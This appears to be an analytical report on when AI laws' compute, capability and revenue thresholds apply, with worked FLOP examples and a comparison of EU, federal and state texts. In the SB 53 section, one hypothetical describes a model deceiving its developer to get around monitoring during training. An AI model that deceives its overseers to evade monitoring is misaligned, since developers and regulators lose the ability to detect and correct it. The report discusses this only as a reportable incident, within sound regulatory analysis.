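# When to measure compute, capability and developer size under AI laws

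## What do AI laws measure, and when can each quantity be known?

Artificial intelligence laws in the European Union and the United States put their strictest duties on a small group of models and companies. Legislators cannot name these in advance, so they set thresholds for measurable quantities: the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much money its developer earns and spends. All of these quantities change during and after a model's development. A model can be below a computation threshold when its main training run ends and above it two months later because the developer kept training it. The developer's revenue can cross a separate threshold in the same two months. Whether the strictest duties apply therefore depends on the status date, which is the date used to decide whether a model or company meets a threshold, and the laws differ on which date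 to use.

### From plan to update

Before training a model, engineers choose its architecture, which is the arrangement of its parameters (the numbers that training will adjust), decide how much data to train on, and reserve specialised chips. From those choices they can then calculate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training will take. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which people often confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

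The next stage is pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, which uses a broad body of text, images or other data to give the model its general abilities. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models treat the model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, not with the smaller experimental runs that often precede it.

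Post-training covers everything after pre-training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs. Its share of total compute used to be small. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its R1 model's compute budget on post-training. They added that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. The share matters because some laws count cumulative compute, which is pre-training compute plus the compute from whatever later training the law includes.

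Once the model works, the developer's own staff may use it to write software or help build the next model before anyone outside has access. This internal use can continue after public release. Deployment means making the model available to third parties; the corresponding phrase in EU law is "placing on the market". Most developers keep training the model after deployment and release updates. On the Commission's reading, all further development by the same developer belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. Operations used in later training therefore add to the model's existing count.

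These stages are less distinct in practice. Erben and colleagues point out that continuous and multi-stage training make it hard to tell where one "training run" ends, and that frequent updates blur the difference between a new model and a changed one. This makes it hard to apply any rule that depends on when a stage ends.

### Compute, size and capability

Some thresholds apply to the model and others to the company that develops it. For models, the main quantity is compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model and gives its provider extra duties. The American texts set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose.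 This criterion covers models that can generate language, or images or video from text.

Developers can predict a model's training compute before training starts, because they plan how they will use thousands of chips before reserving them. A recital of the AI Act gives this reason for expecting providers to know in advance whether a model will cross the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer is typically certain enough about this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, and that it decides how much compute to allocate three to four weeks before the run. They acknowledge that these figures rest on limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. It seems safe to say that developers know before the run begins, but the exact number of weeks is uncertain.

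The pre-training compute figure is final when the run ends, but the cumulative figure grows for as long as the developer keeps training the model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again after every round. This would settle the figure earlier, but it would leave out fine-tuning, which they say can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

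Engineers fix a model's parameter count when they choose its architecture, so it is the first of these quantities to be known exactly. Ordinary training changes the parameters' values but not their number. Developers can later reduce the count by pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little, or increase it by adding new ones, for example as extra layers, and then continuing training. Distillation trains a separate, usually smaller model to imitate a larger one. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision but doesn't change the count. A pruned model has fewer parameters than its parent but the same amount of training behind it, so under a law based only on size, a model could fall back below a threshold it had already crossed.

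Distillation is also a problem for measuring compute. The Commission lets a provider leave out the compute used to train the parent model, so a distilled model can be small by both measures and still have learned a good deal from a very large one.

The AI Act mentions parameter count, but no provision depends on it alone. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when it designates a systemic-risk model by its own decision. In the copy on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, the number of parameters comes first, before the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute, but no figure is given. The Act's only parameter figure is in a recital, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission turned this into the 10^23 FLOP criterion, reasoning that a billion-parameter model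 typically takes about that much compute to train when the data set is large. The definition of a frontier model in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on the subject, contains no parameter test.

The Commission's own examples give good reason to prefer compute to parameter count here. To justify the 10^23 FLOP threshold, it estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text). Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover the first model but not the second, while the 10^23 FLOP threshold covers the second but not the first.

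Legislators worry about what a model can do, and neither number measures that. A capability threshold addresses it directly, because duties begin at a level of ability that somebody has tested or judged. Before training, however, developers can forecast ability only roughly. Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute correlates strongly with a model's success at predicting the next token and less strongly with its average performance over many tasks, but doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. Developers can run tests once a partly trained version exists, but no result is final, because post-training or a better method of using the model can raise the score later.

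The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a better model, so whether a model meets it can, in principle, change even if its developer does nothing.

### Revenue and spending

Thresholds on the developer exist to spare small companies. In the American texts, a company must have a frontier model and pass a financial test to become a large frontier developer, which brings heavier duties. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has two tiers. The lower tier requires more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. The upper tier, for a "very large frontier developer", requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both tiers include the company's affiliates and cover the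 preceding 36 months.

Spending is easier to predict than revenue, because a company budgets for its spending, while its revenue depends on customers. A developer that reserves chips for a frontier run knows most of the cost before the run starts. Both figures are final only when the accounts for the period close, and even then an auditor may correct them. Under the bill, development spending counts when a company pays or incurs it, so the accounting treatment of the expense doesn't change the figure. But because affiliates count, a merger can put a developer over the threshold in a day, with no change in its models and no new sales.

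Revenue and spending totals also differ from compute totals in that they can fall. Revenue can drop in a bad year, and an expensive training run eventually falls outside a 36-month spending window. A company can therefore gain the status, lose it and gain it again.

### Two ways to count operations

Heim and Koessler observe that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, as do Erben and colleagues. The Commission lets the provider choose the method and describes two approaches.

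The first starts from the architecture. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition; working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Tokens count each time the model sees them. One of the Commission's eight examples learned from only 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

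The formula gives too high a figure for a "mixture of experts" model if the full parameter count is inserted, because only some of the parameters are used for any given token. It also leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text being processed, so the figure is too low when that computation is large.

The second approach starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips reach. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Since many chips run much faster at low precision, H has to be the peak speed for the precision the developer used.

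An example shows how the two fit together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and intends to train it on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The company has 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. It expects 40% utilisation and has set aside 33 days, or about 2.85 million seconds:

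8,000 × (2.85 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Both estimates are 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Their agreement proves little at this stage, because the planners chose 33 days to give the chips enough time to process 15 trillion tokens.

Now suppose the run has finished. The company found more good data partway through and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The job took 36 days, and the chips averaged 38% of their peak speed. The architecture-based figure is 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 9.36 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hardware-based figure is 9.35 × 10^24. This time the agreement is informative, because the token count comes from the training data records and the chip-hours come from the data centre's records. Erben and colleagues would have regulators require both figures, since a wide gap between them may point to a false report.

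The hardware-based figure is the more sensitive of the two in this case. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because that takes less memory than storing the earlier result. The Commission allows a provider to leave out this repeated work, but software that monitors the chips may well include it. If the monitoring showed 41% utilisation instead of 38% because it counted repeated work, the same run would come out at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. For a dense model of known size, the architecture-based count looks more reliable. For an unusual design with no simple formula, the chip records may be the only basis for an estimate.

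After pre-training, the model can use another 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP before it reaches the EU threshold, which is just under 7% of what pre-training used. If post-training adds 1%, the usual figure that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, the total stays below the threshold at about 9.45 × 10^24. At 14%, their largest case, it rises to 1.07 × 10^25. If post-training takes up 20% of the whole budget, as in the estimate for DeepSeek's R1, the total reaches 1.17 × 10^25. In these two larger cases, the model crosses the threshold only during post-training, although the Commission treats the plan, the finished pre-training run and the fine-tuned model as the same model.

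### The 30% margin

Estimates made before a run cannot be exact, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines let a provider use any method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must document its assumptions, its method and the uncertainty.

For the model in the example, a reported estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure lies anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. The top of that range is well over the 10^25 threshold, so a provider can report a number below it, in good faith and by an approved method, for a model that is actually above it. This can happen with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, because 30% more than 7.7 × 10^24 is about 10^25. Conversely, a model reported at 1.4 × 10^25 might have used slightly less than 10^25.

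The margin determines how wrong an estimate may be and still count as a proper one. The threshold in Article 51 of the Act still applies to the amount of computation used, and the guidelines do not raise it to 1.3 × 10^25 for cautious providers. Nor do they have a special rule for a range that straddles the threshold; they compare the estimated value itself with it. A provider whose estimate meets the threshold should notify the Commission, even before training is complete, while one whose estimate falls short should closely monitor its actual and expected compute for the whole life of the model. The company that estimated 9.0 × 10^24 therefore owes no notification based on that figure, but it has to keep the calculation up to date. Once post-training is under way, the figure to compare with the threshold is the running total.

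An error of this size could change whether a law covers a model close to its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the details of measurement were not critical, because the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, 30% corresponds to a little over two months of growth. Their argument is sound for identifying the few models at the frontier, which will exceed any fixed threshold by a wide margin, but it does not help with models close to the threshold. Such cases are unlikely to stay rare. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

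The guidelines also allow the same 30% margin before and after a training run, which is more than finished runs need. Before the run, the developer has to guess utilisation, and the data set may still grow. Afterwards, the developer knows the exact number of parameters and tokens and can probably estimate compute to within a few per cent for a dense model. A tighter margin for finished runs would mean little extra work for developers, and it would narrow the range of models whose status depends on which acceptable estimate their provider reported.

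Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

### The thresholds in law

The EU figures are already law. The text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and allows the Commission to amend it. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

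The American federal compute threshold is only a proposal. Executive Order 14110 introduced a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER bill would set the federal threshold at 10^26, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms that the count covers the original training run and later substantial modifications. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill lapses if the Congress that ends in January 2027 does not pass it. California and New York have enacted laws with the same compute threshold and separate financial tests.

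| Legal text | Quantity | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(1) | Capability | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Cumulative compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, data, compute and other criteria | No figure for parameters, data or compute | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
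| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Training compute, with type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP | Guidance, not binding |
| FRONTIER bill: frontier model | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Federal bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER bill: large frontier developer | Revenue and AI spending | More than $50 million and at least $1 billion | Federal bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER bill: very large frontier developer | Revenue and AI spending | More than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Federal bill, not enacted |
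| California and New York frontier-model laws | Training compute; developer's finances | More than 10^26 operations; separate financial tests | Enacted |

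## Does the duty begin when training is planned, started or finished?

A developer training a model above one of these compute thresholds commits the chips, starts the run, passes the threshold partway through and finishes some weeks later. Erben and colleagues put the typical length of a full run at two to six months, so these dates can be months apart. Under EU law, the first duty arises when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. Under the American state laws, a developer gains its status only once it has started training, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether starting is enough.

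### The EU's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the compute threshold or when it becomes known that the model will meet it, whichever happens first. The provider must give notice without delay and within two weeks at most. Recital 112 assumes that providers plan their compute in advance. According to the recital, early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate a release and start working with the provider. This matters most for models that the provider plans to release as open source, because the measures that the Act requires may be harder to take after release.

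Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider arrived at it.

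The guidelines go further than Article 52 of the Act, which applies when it "becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, notice may be due once the provider can foresee that crossing is "reasonably likely". Suppose a company has booked chips for a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with an option to extend it to 1.2 × 10^25 if early results are good. The company doesn't know that its model will cross the threshold, but if its early results are usually good, it can foresee that the model probably will. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission's version is still more workable, because under a strict knowledge test a provider could postpone its notice by leaving the last part of its compute budget undecided.

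In the European Commission's view, a model becomes a systemic-risk model when it meets the condition, not merely when its provider gives notice. From then on, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A run planned at 10^26 FLOP passes 10^25 a tenth of the way through, but a run planned at 1.1 × 10^25 passes it only in the last tenth, so nearly all of its training happens after the notice and before the model has the status. Yet under the guidelines, providers should also assess and reduce risk throughout the model's life, including the pre-training run, which fits awkwardly with a status that begins partway through that run.

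A provider can send arguments with its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Before training there is no model to test, so the guidelines allow forecasts of benchmark scores, for example from the results of smaller models. Erben and colleagues expect providers to find this case difficult to make so early, and suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones. The provider's duties continue unless the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted. If a provider doesn't send a notice, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties then date from when the model met the condition rather than from the designation.

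All of this applies only if the company plans to offer the model in the EU, because a provider under the Act is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. When the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the Commission expected notices from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model, as long as they intended to place it on the market later. A company that trains a model only for its own staff could therefore argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

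### When a provider knows enough

The phrase "it becomes known" has to be tied to a date that a regulator can check. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer could notify the regulator, and weigh how much the developer knows at each point against how much time the regulator has left. The scaling experiments in the list are smaller training runs that help the developer predict how the full run will go.

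| Point in development | Typical timing | For giving notice here | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Most time to prepare | Very uncertain compute estimate |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Basic specifications exist | Estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Estimate rests on test data | Methods may still change |
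| Commitment of pre-training resources | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence, with most of the compute still unspent | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Direct measurement is possible | Late for prevention |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | Exact figure | Too late for prevention |

They would start the duty when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then the developer has finished its scaling experiments, fixed the configuration and set aside the chips, so it can estimate the run's compute well, but it hasn't yet used most of it. They would also have the developer report more than the Commission's guidelines require, including the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest durations it has planned for. The range of durations would be particularly useful for a run close to the threshold,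 since it would show whether any planned version of the run would cross it. The developer would submit a more detailed report when training ends and another when the model is final.

Their timings for this point are inconsistent. The table in their study puts the commitment at days to two weeks before training, while their summary says developers settle compute allocation three to four weeks before. With a two-week deadline, the difference determines whether the Commission must be notified before the run starts. A developer that commits its chips three weeks ahead must notify the Commission at least a week before the start. One that commits them three days ahead has until 11 days into the run, and by then a steady 100-day run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP will have used 1.65 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent most such cases, but requiring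 notice before the run starts would prevent all of them.

The gap hardly matters for testing. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its evaluations, and even a notice on day 11 of a two-month run leaves more than four weeks before the run ends. The gap matters more for security, because the developer has to start protecting the model on its first day.

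Their proposal depends on training happening in separate runs. If a developer updates a model continuously, with no clear start or end, they suggest requiring notice when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They don't say how long that period should be.

### "Initiated the training of"

In California, a plan to train a model has no legal effect by itself. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives combines the same two phrases. On the first day of a training run, the model has used almost no compute. If it doesn't yet count as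 a frontier model, the developer isn't a frontier developer until the run passes 10^26 operations.

Ordinary English suggests a less strict reading. People say that someone has started building a bridge before any bridge exists. On that reading, "was trained" describes the model as it will be after the run, and the developer has the status from the start of the run. The strict reading also makes "initiated the training of" almost redundant, because the words would matter only for a run that had already passed 10^26 and was still going. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

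The weakest interpretation of "was trained" seems to be that training must be complete. Both definitions add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the count, so training may never be complete.

SB 53 has a further clause, absent from the federal bill, that covers a developer that has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to meet the threshold. A developer can only intend to use compute that it hasn't used yet, so the clause makes sense only if a run still below 10^26 can count. Anyone who has started a run and intends to take it past 10^26 is therefore a frontier developer in California.

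SB 53 doesn't settle whether a half-trained model is a frontier model, and most of the act's duties refer to the model. A developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models, for example when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suppose a model does this at 7 × 10^25 operations, halfway through a run planned at 1.4 × 10^26. The company is a frontier developer, but if "was trained" is read strictly, the model is not yet a frontier model and the company has no incident to report. However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the "development" of a frontier model, and much of that development happens before the model reaches 10^26 operations. A court would therefore probably count a model still in training as a frontier model.

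The dispute about developer status matters only to a company attempting its first training run above 10^26, because a company that has already trained a model of that size has the status whatever happens in its next run. The dispute about the unfinished model matters to both kinds of company.

The federal bill is harder to apply to an unfinished run. It lacks the words "intends to use", and it limits foundation models, the wider class that includes frontier models, to those "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A model on its tenth day of training isn't available to anyone and probably isn't being used. The bridge argument still applies, so the bill may well cover the developer from the start, but a company could reasonably argue otherwise. A court might also treat the omission of "intends to use" as deliberate, because the bill follows California's definitions closely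 elsewhere. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding "or intends to use" and extending the commerce clause to models in training. The bill is still in committee.

The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definition of a frontier developer, including the phrase "intends to use". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

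Illinois appears to have taken a different approach. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model and doesn't mention intended compute. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". That is true of the compute figure and the revenue test, but if the signed law kept the engrossed wording, it may not be true for a company in the middle of its first large training run.

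Another provision of the engrossed Illinois text supports an early date. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The ban on development would make little sense if a model didn't count as a frontier model until most of its development was over. The New York State Senate's bill contains a similar ban.

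Each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider how well a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definitions will apply, and it must aim to make this clear earlier where possible. It must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict when a definition depends on a company's intention, which exists early but is hard for outsiders to check. The department might do better to use signed contracts for chips, which come a little later but leave a written record.

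### Two earlier designs

The United States has tried imposing a duty at the planning stage. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies that were developing the most powerful models, or showed an intent to do so, to report both current and planned training activities. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to this order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

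The order required companies to report their plans and also, as Erben and colleagues describe, the existence and location of any computing cluster with a peak capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of exactly that size would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A company that owns such a cluster may not be planning a frontier run, but it could finish one within about a month of deciding to. Clusters are also much easier to detect than companies' plans.

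California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month, went beyond reporting. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would have had to protect a covered model and its future derivatives against theft and misuse before starting to train it. The developer would also have had to build the capability to shut everything down promptly, including the training itself, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General. A separate group of duties, including assessing whether the model could cause critical harm, would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything other than training and evaluation.

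SB 1047 also defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, yet it imposed duties before training a covered model. Developers could not have met those duties if a model became covered only after the operations had taken place. The California legislature had therefore used similar wording to cover future models a year before SB 53, which strengthens the broad reading of SB 53. But SB 53 dropped the list of pre-training duties, and a developer could argue that the legislature had moved away from starting duties early. The words "intends to use" make that argument hard to sustain for developer status, but it has some force on whether an unfinished model is a frontier model.

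A covered model under SB 1047 also had to cost more than $100 million to train, based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. Prices can change considerably during a long run. Performing 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at a hypothetical price of $2.00 an hour. If the price fell to $1.40 before the run ended, the same work would cost $98 million, and a law that used the later price would no longer cover the model. Because the bill fixed the price at the start of training, later price changes could not affect coverage, and the developer could calculate the cost in advance from an estimate of the chip-hours needed.

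The bill had a weakness that the EU rule avoids. A developer that planned a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then extended it to 1.05 × 10^26 would have crossed the threshold without meeting the bill's pre-training requirements, and it would have been too late to meet them. Under Article 52, the same change of plan starts a new two-week period when the provider learns that its model will cross the threshold.

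### Arguments for an early and a late date

Much of the case for an early date is that regulators and developers need time to prepare. A regulator that first hears of a model when training ends has to find staff and set up evaluations while the developer prepares to release it. Developers often need longer to secure a model than to test it. The model's parameters, or weights, exist from the first day of training, and the developer saves copies of them throughout the run. A thief who takes a copy at 80% of the planned compute gets most of what the developer paid for. Securing a data centre halfway through a run is also likely to be slower and more expensive than securing it beforehand.

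The model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company has access. It may behave dangerously in its reinforcement learning environments, or the developer's staff may start using an early version for their work. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. But if a model becomes a frontier model only at 10^26 operations, staff could use it for weeks before that point without the company having to mention it.

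One argument for a late date is that plans are unreliable. Erben and colleagues describe compute estimates at the infrastructure stage as very uncertain, and developers stop runs when results disappoint or money runs short. A duty based on plans would therefore apply to some models that never exist. Early notice also gives a regulator little information about risk, as Erben and colleagues concede about their own proposal, because nobody has trained the model yet. And a planned compute budget is commercially sensitive. The Commission must keep such information confidential, but sharing it still increases the risk of a leak.

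How strong these objections are depends on what the developer has to do. If a company abandons a run after notifying the Commission, it has wasted the time it spent reporting and explaining a number. Under SB 1047 it would already have paid for security measures, a shutdown system and a published protocol. Some of that spending would help with its next run, but a small company might not do another. A duty to assess what the model can do would be worse still at the planning stage, because the developer could only guess. The uncertainty of plans is therefore a good argument against early capability assessments, but a weak one against early notice or security requirements. A developer can protect the weights from the start without knowing how capable the model will be.

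### A run stopped at 60%

Suppose a company plans to train a model in the spring of 2028, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 100 days. It intends to sell the model in the EU and the United States, meets every financial test, and has never trained anything this large. It commits the chips ten days before the start. On day 60 it abandons the run because of poor results.

Training has by then used 9.0 × 10^25 operations. It passed the EU threshold on day 7 and would have passed the American one on day 67. The table shows what each text would require if it were in force. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed wording. The "broad reading" treats a run as the training of a frontier model from its first day, and the "strict reading" does so only after the run has used more than 10^26 operations.

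| Text | Up to the start of training | From the start to day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice without delay once the chips are committed | Notice by day 4 at the latest; systemic-risk status from day 7 |
| California | Nothing | Frontier developer from day 0; published safety framework; incident reports on the broad reading |
| New York | Disclosure statement on file by day 0, on the broad reading | Same as California |
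| Illinois, broad reading | Disclosure statement on file by day 0 | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois, strict reading | Nothing | Nothing |
| FRONTIER bill, broad reading | Nothing | Frontier developer from day 0, but no framework due before day 90 |
| FRONTIER bill, strict reading | Nothing | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14110 with the Commerce proposal | Planned run in a quarterly report | Current run in a quarterly report |
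| SB 1047 | Security, shutdown capability and published safety protocol | Continued compliance with the protocol |

California's SB 53 has no grace period for the safety framework, so a new entrant should have it ready on the day training starts. The federal bill allows 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, or a year after enactment if that is later. Leaving aside that second date and the bill's monthly size test, the framework would be due on day 90 under the broad reading of the wording, a month after this company gave up. If the run had continued, the strict reading would have made it due on day 157, 67 days later.

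After the company abandons the run, it has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. It therefore seems to stop being a frontier developer on day 60 under the California and New York definitions, although neither definition says so expressly. If it had only paused the run and still meant to finish, it would still be a frontier developer. Because the difference depends entirely on the company's intent, a company that wanted to escape its duties for a few months would have a reason to call a pause an abandonment.

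In the EU, the model's compute is still nine times the threshold. But if the company never places the model on the EU market, it is doubtful that it was ever a provider under the Act, even though the European Commission would have expected its notice. If the company had instead planned 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.0 × 10^24, it would have owed the notice, but its model would never have met the compute threshold. The guidelines' section on notification has no procedure for withdrawing a notice after a run has stopped, so the company would presumably write to the AI Office again.

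The company might also release the day-60 model rather than scrap it. In the EU, the company would then have to meet all the duties for a systemic-risk model, unless the Commission accepted its arguments for an exemption. Under the American texts, the model would not be a frontier model, because its training stopped 10^25 operations short of the threshold, and the company would not have to publish a transparency report for it.

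## Does later training by the same developer count towards the total?

A developer that releases a model just below a compute threshold will usually keep training it. California's law, the federal bill and the EU guidelines all add that later training to the model's total, so a model can cross a threshold months after its release. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting compute only until pre-training ends. At the time, developers used little compute for anything else. They have since used much more for reinforcement learning, so the proposal is now hard to defend.

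### "Material" and "substantial" modifications

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a compute total. Besides the original training run, the total includes the compute that the developer later uses to change an existing foundation model, through "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has almost the same clause but ends with "other substantial modification". Both name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the different adjective matters only for other kinds of training.

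SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so the phrase has its ordinary meaning, roughly a change big enough to matter. Resuming pre-training on newer data six months after release is clearly material, so California counts that compute towards the total, even though it is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

The clause covers "any" subsequent fine-tuning, so even small updates should count towards the total. A developer might argue that the word "other" makes fine-tuning one kind of material modification, and that fine-tuning too slight to be material therefore doesn't count. On that reading, a developer could leave out forty updates of 5 × 10^23 operations each, which together add 2 × 10^25, if none was material by itself.

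The federal phrase is more troublesome because the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and enabling a new fine-tuning capability, none of which needs much training compute. The definition also covers only frontier models, whereas the compute clause has to apply to models that haven't yet reached 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, the resumed pre-training might not count unless a court treated it as part of the original run.

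This looks like a drafting accident. The bill uses "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework, so the drafters probably needed another term for changes to models and defined it with transparency reports in mind. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications, and criteria written for changes in deployment could determine which operations count towards the total. Congress could avoid the problem by writing "or other training" in the compute clause.

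### Should the count stop at pre-training?

Heim and Koessler's most basic argument was that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's performance, describe pre-training compute, so a total that includes other training has no experimental link to capability. They also thought fine-tuning used too little compute to make much difference. Their practical objections were that repeated measurement and reporting would be a burden, and that other companies do much of the fine-tuning, so a rule that covered it would also regulate many more companies.

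The practical objection is much weaker when a rule covers only the developer's own training. No additional companies come under the law, and the developer already has records of its chip use, so it only has to keep a running total. Because that total can't fall, each model crosses a threshold at most once. A small update that leaves the model below the threshold doesn't require a new report.

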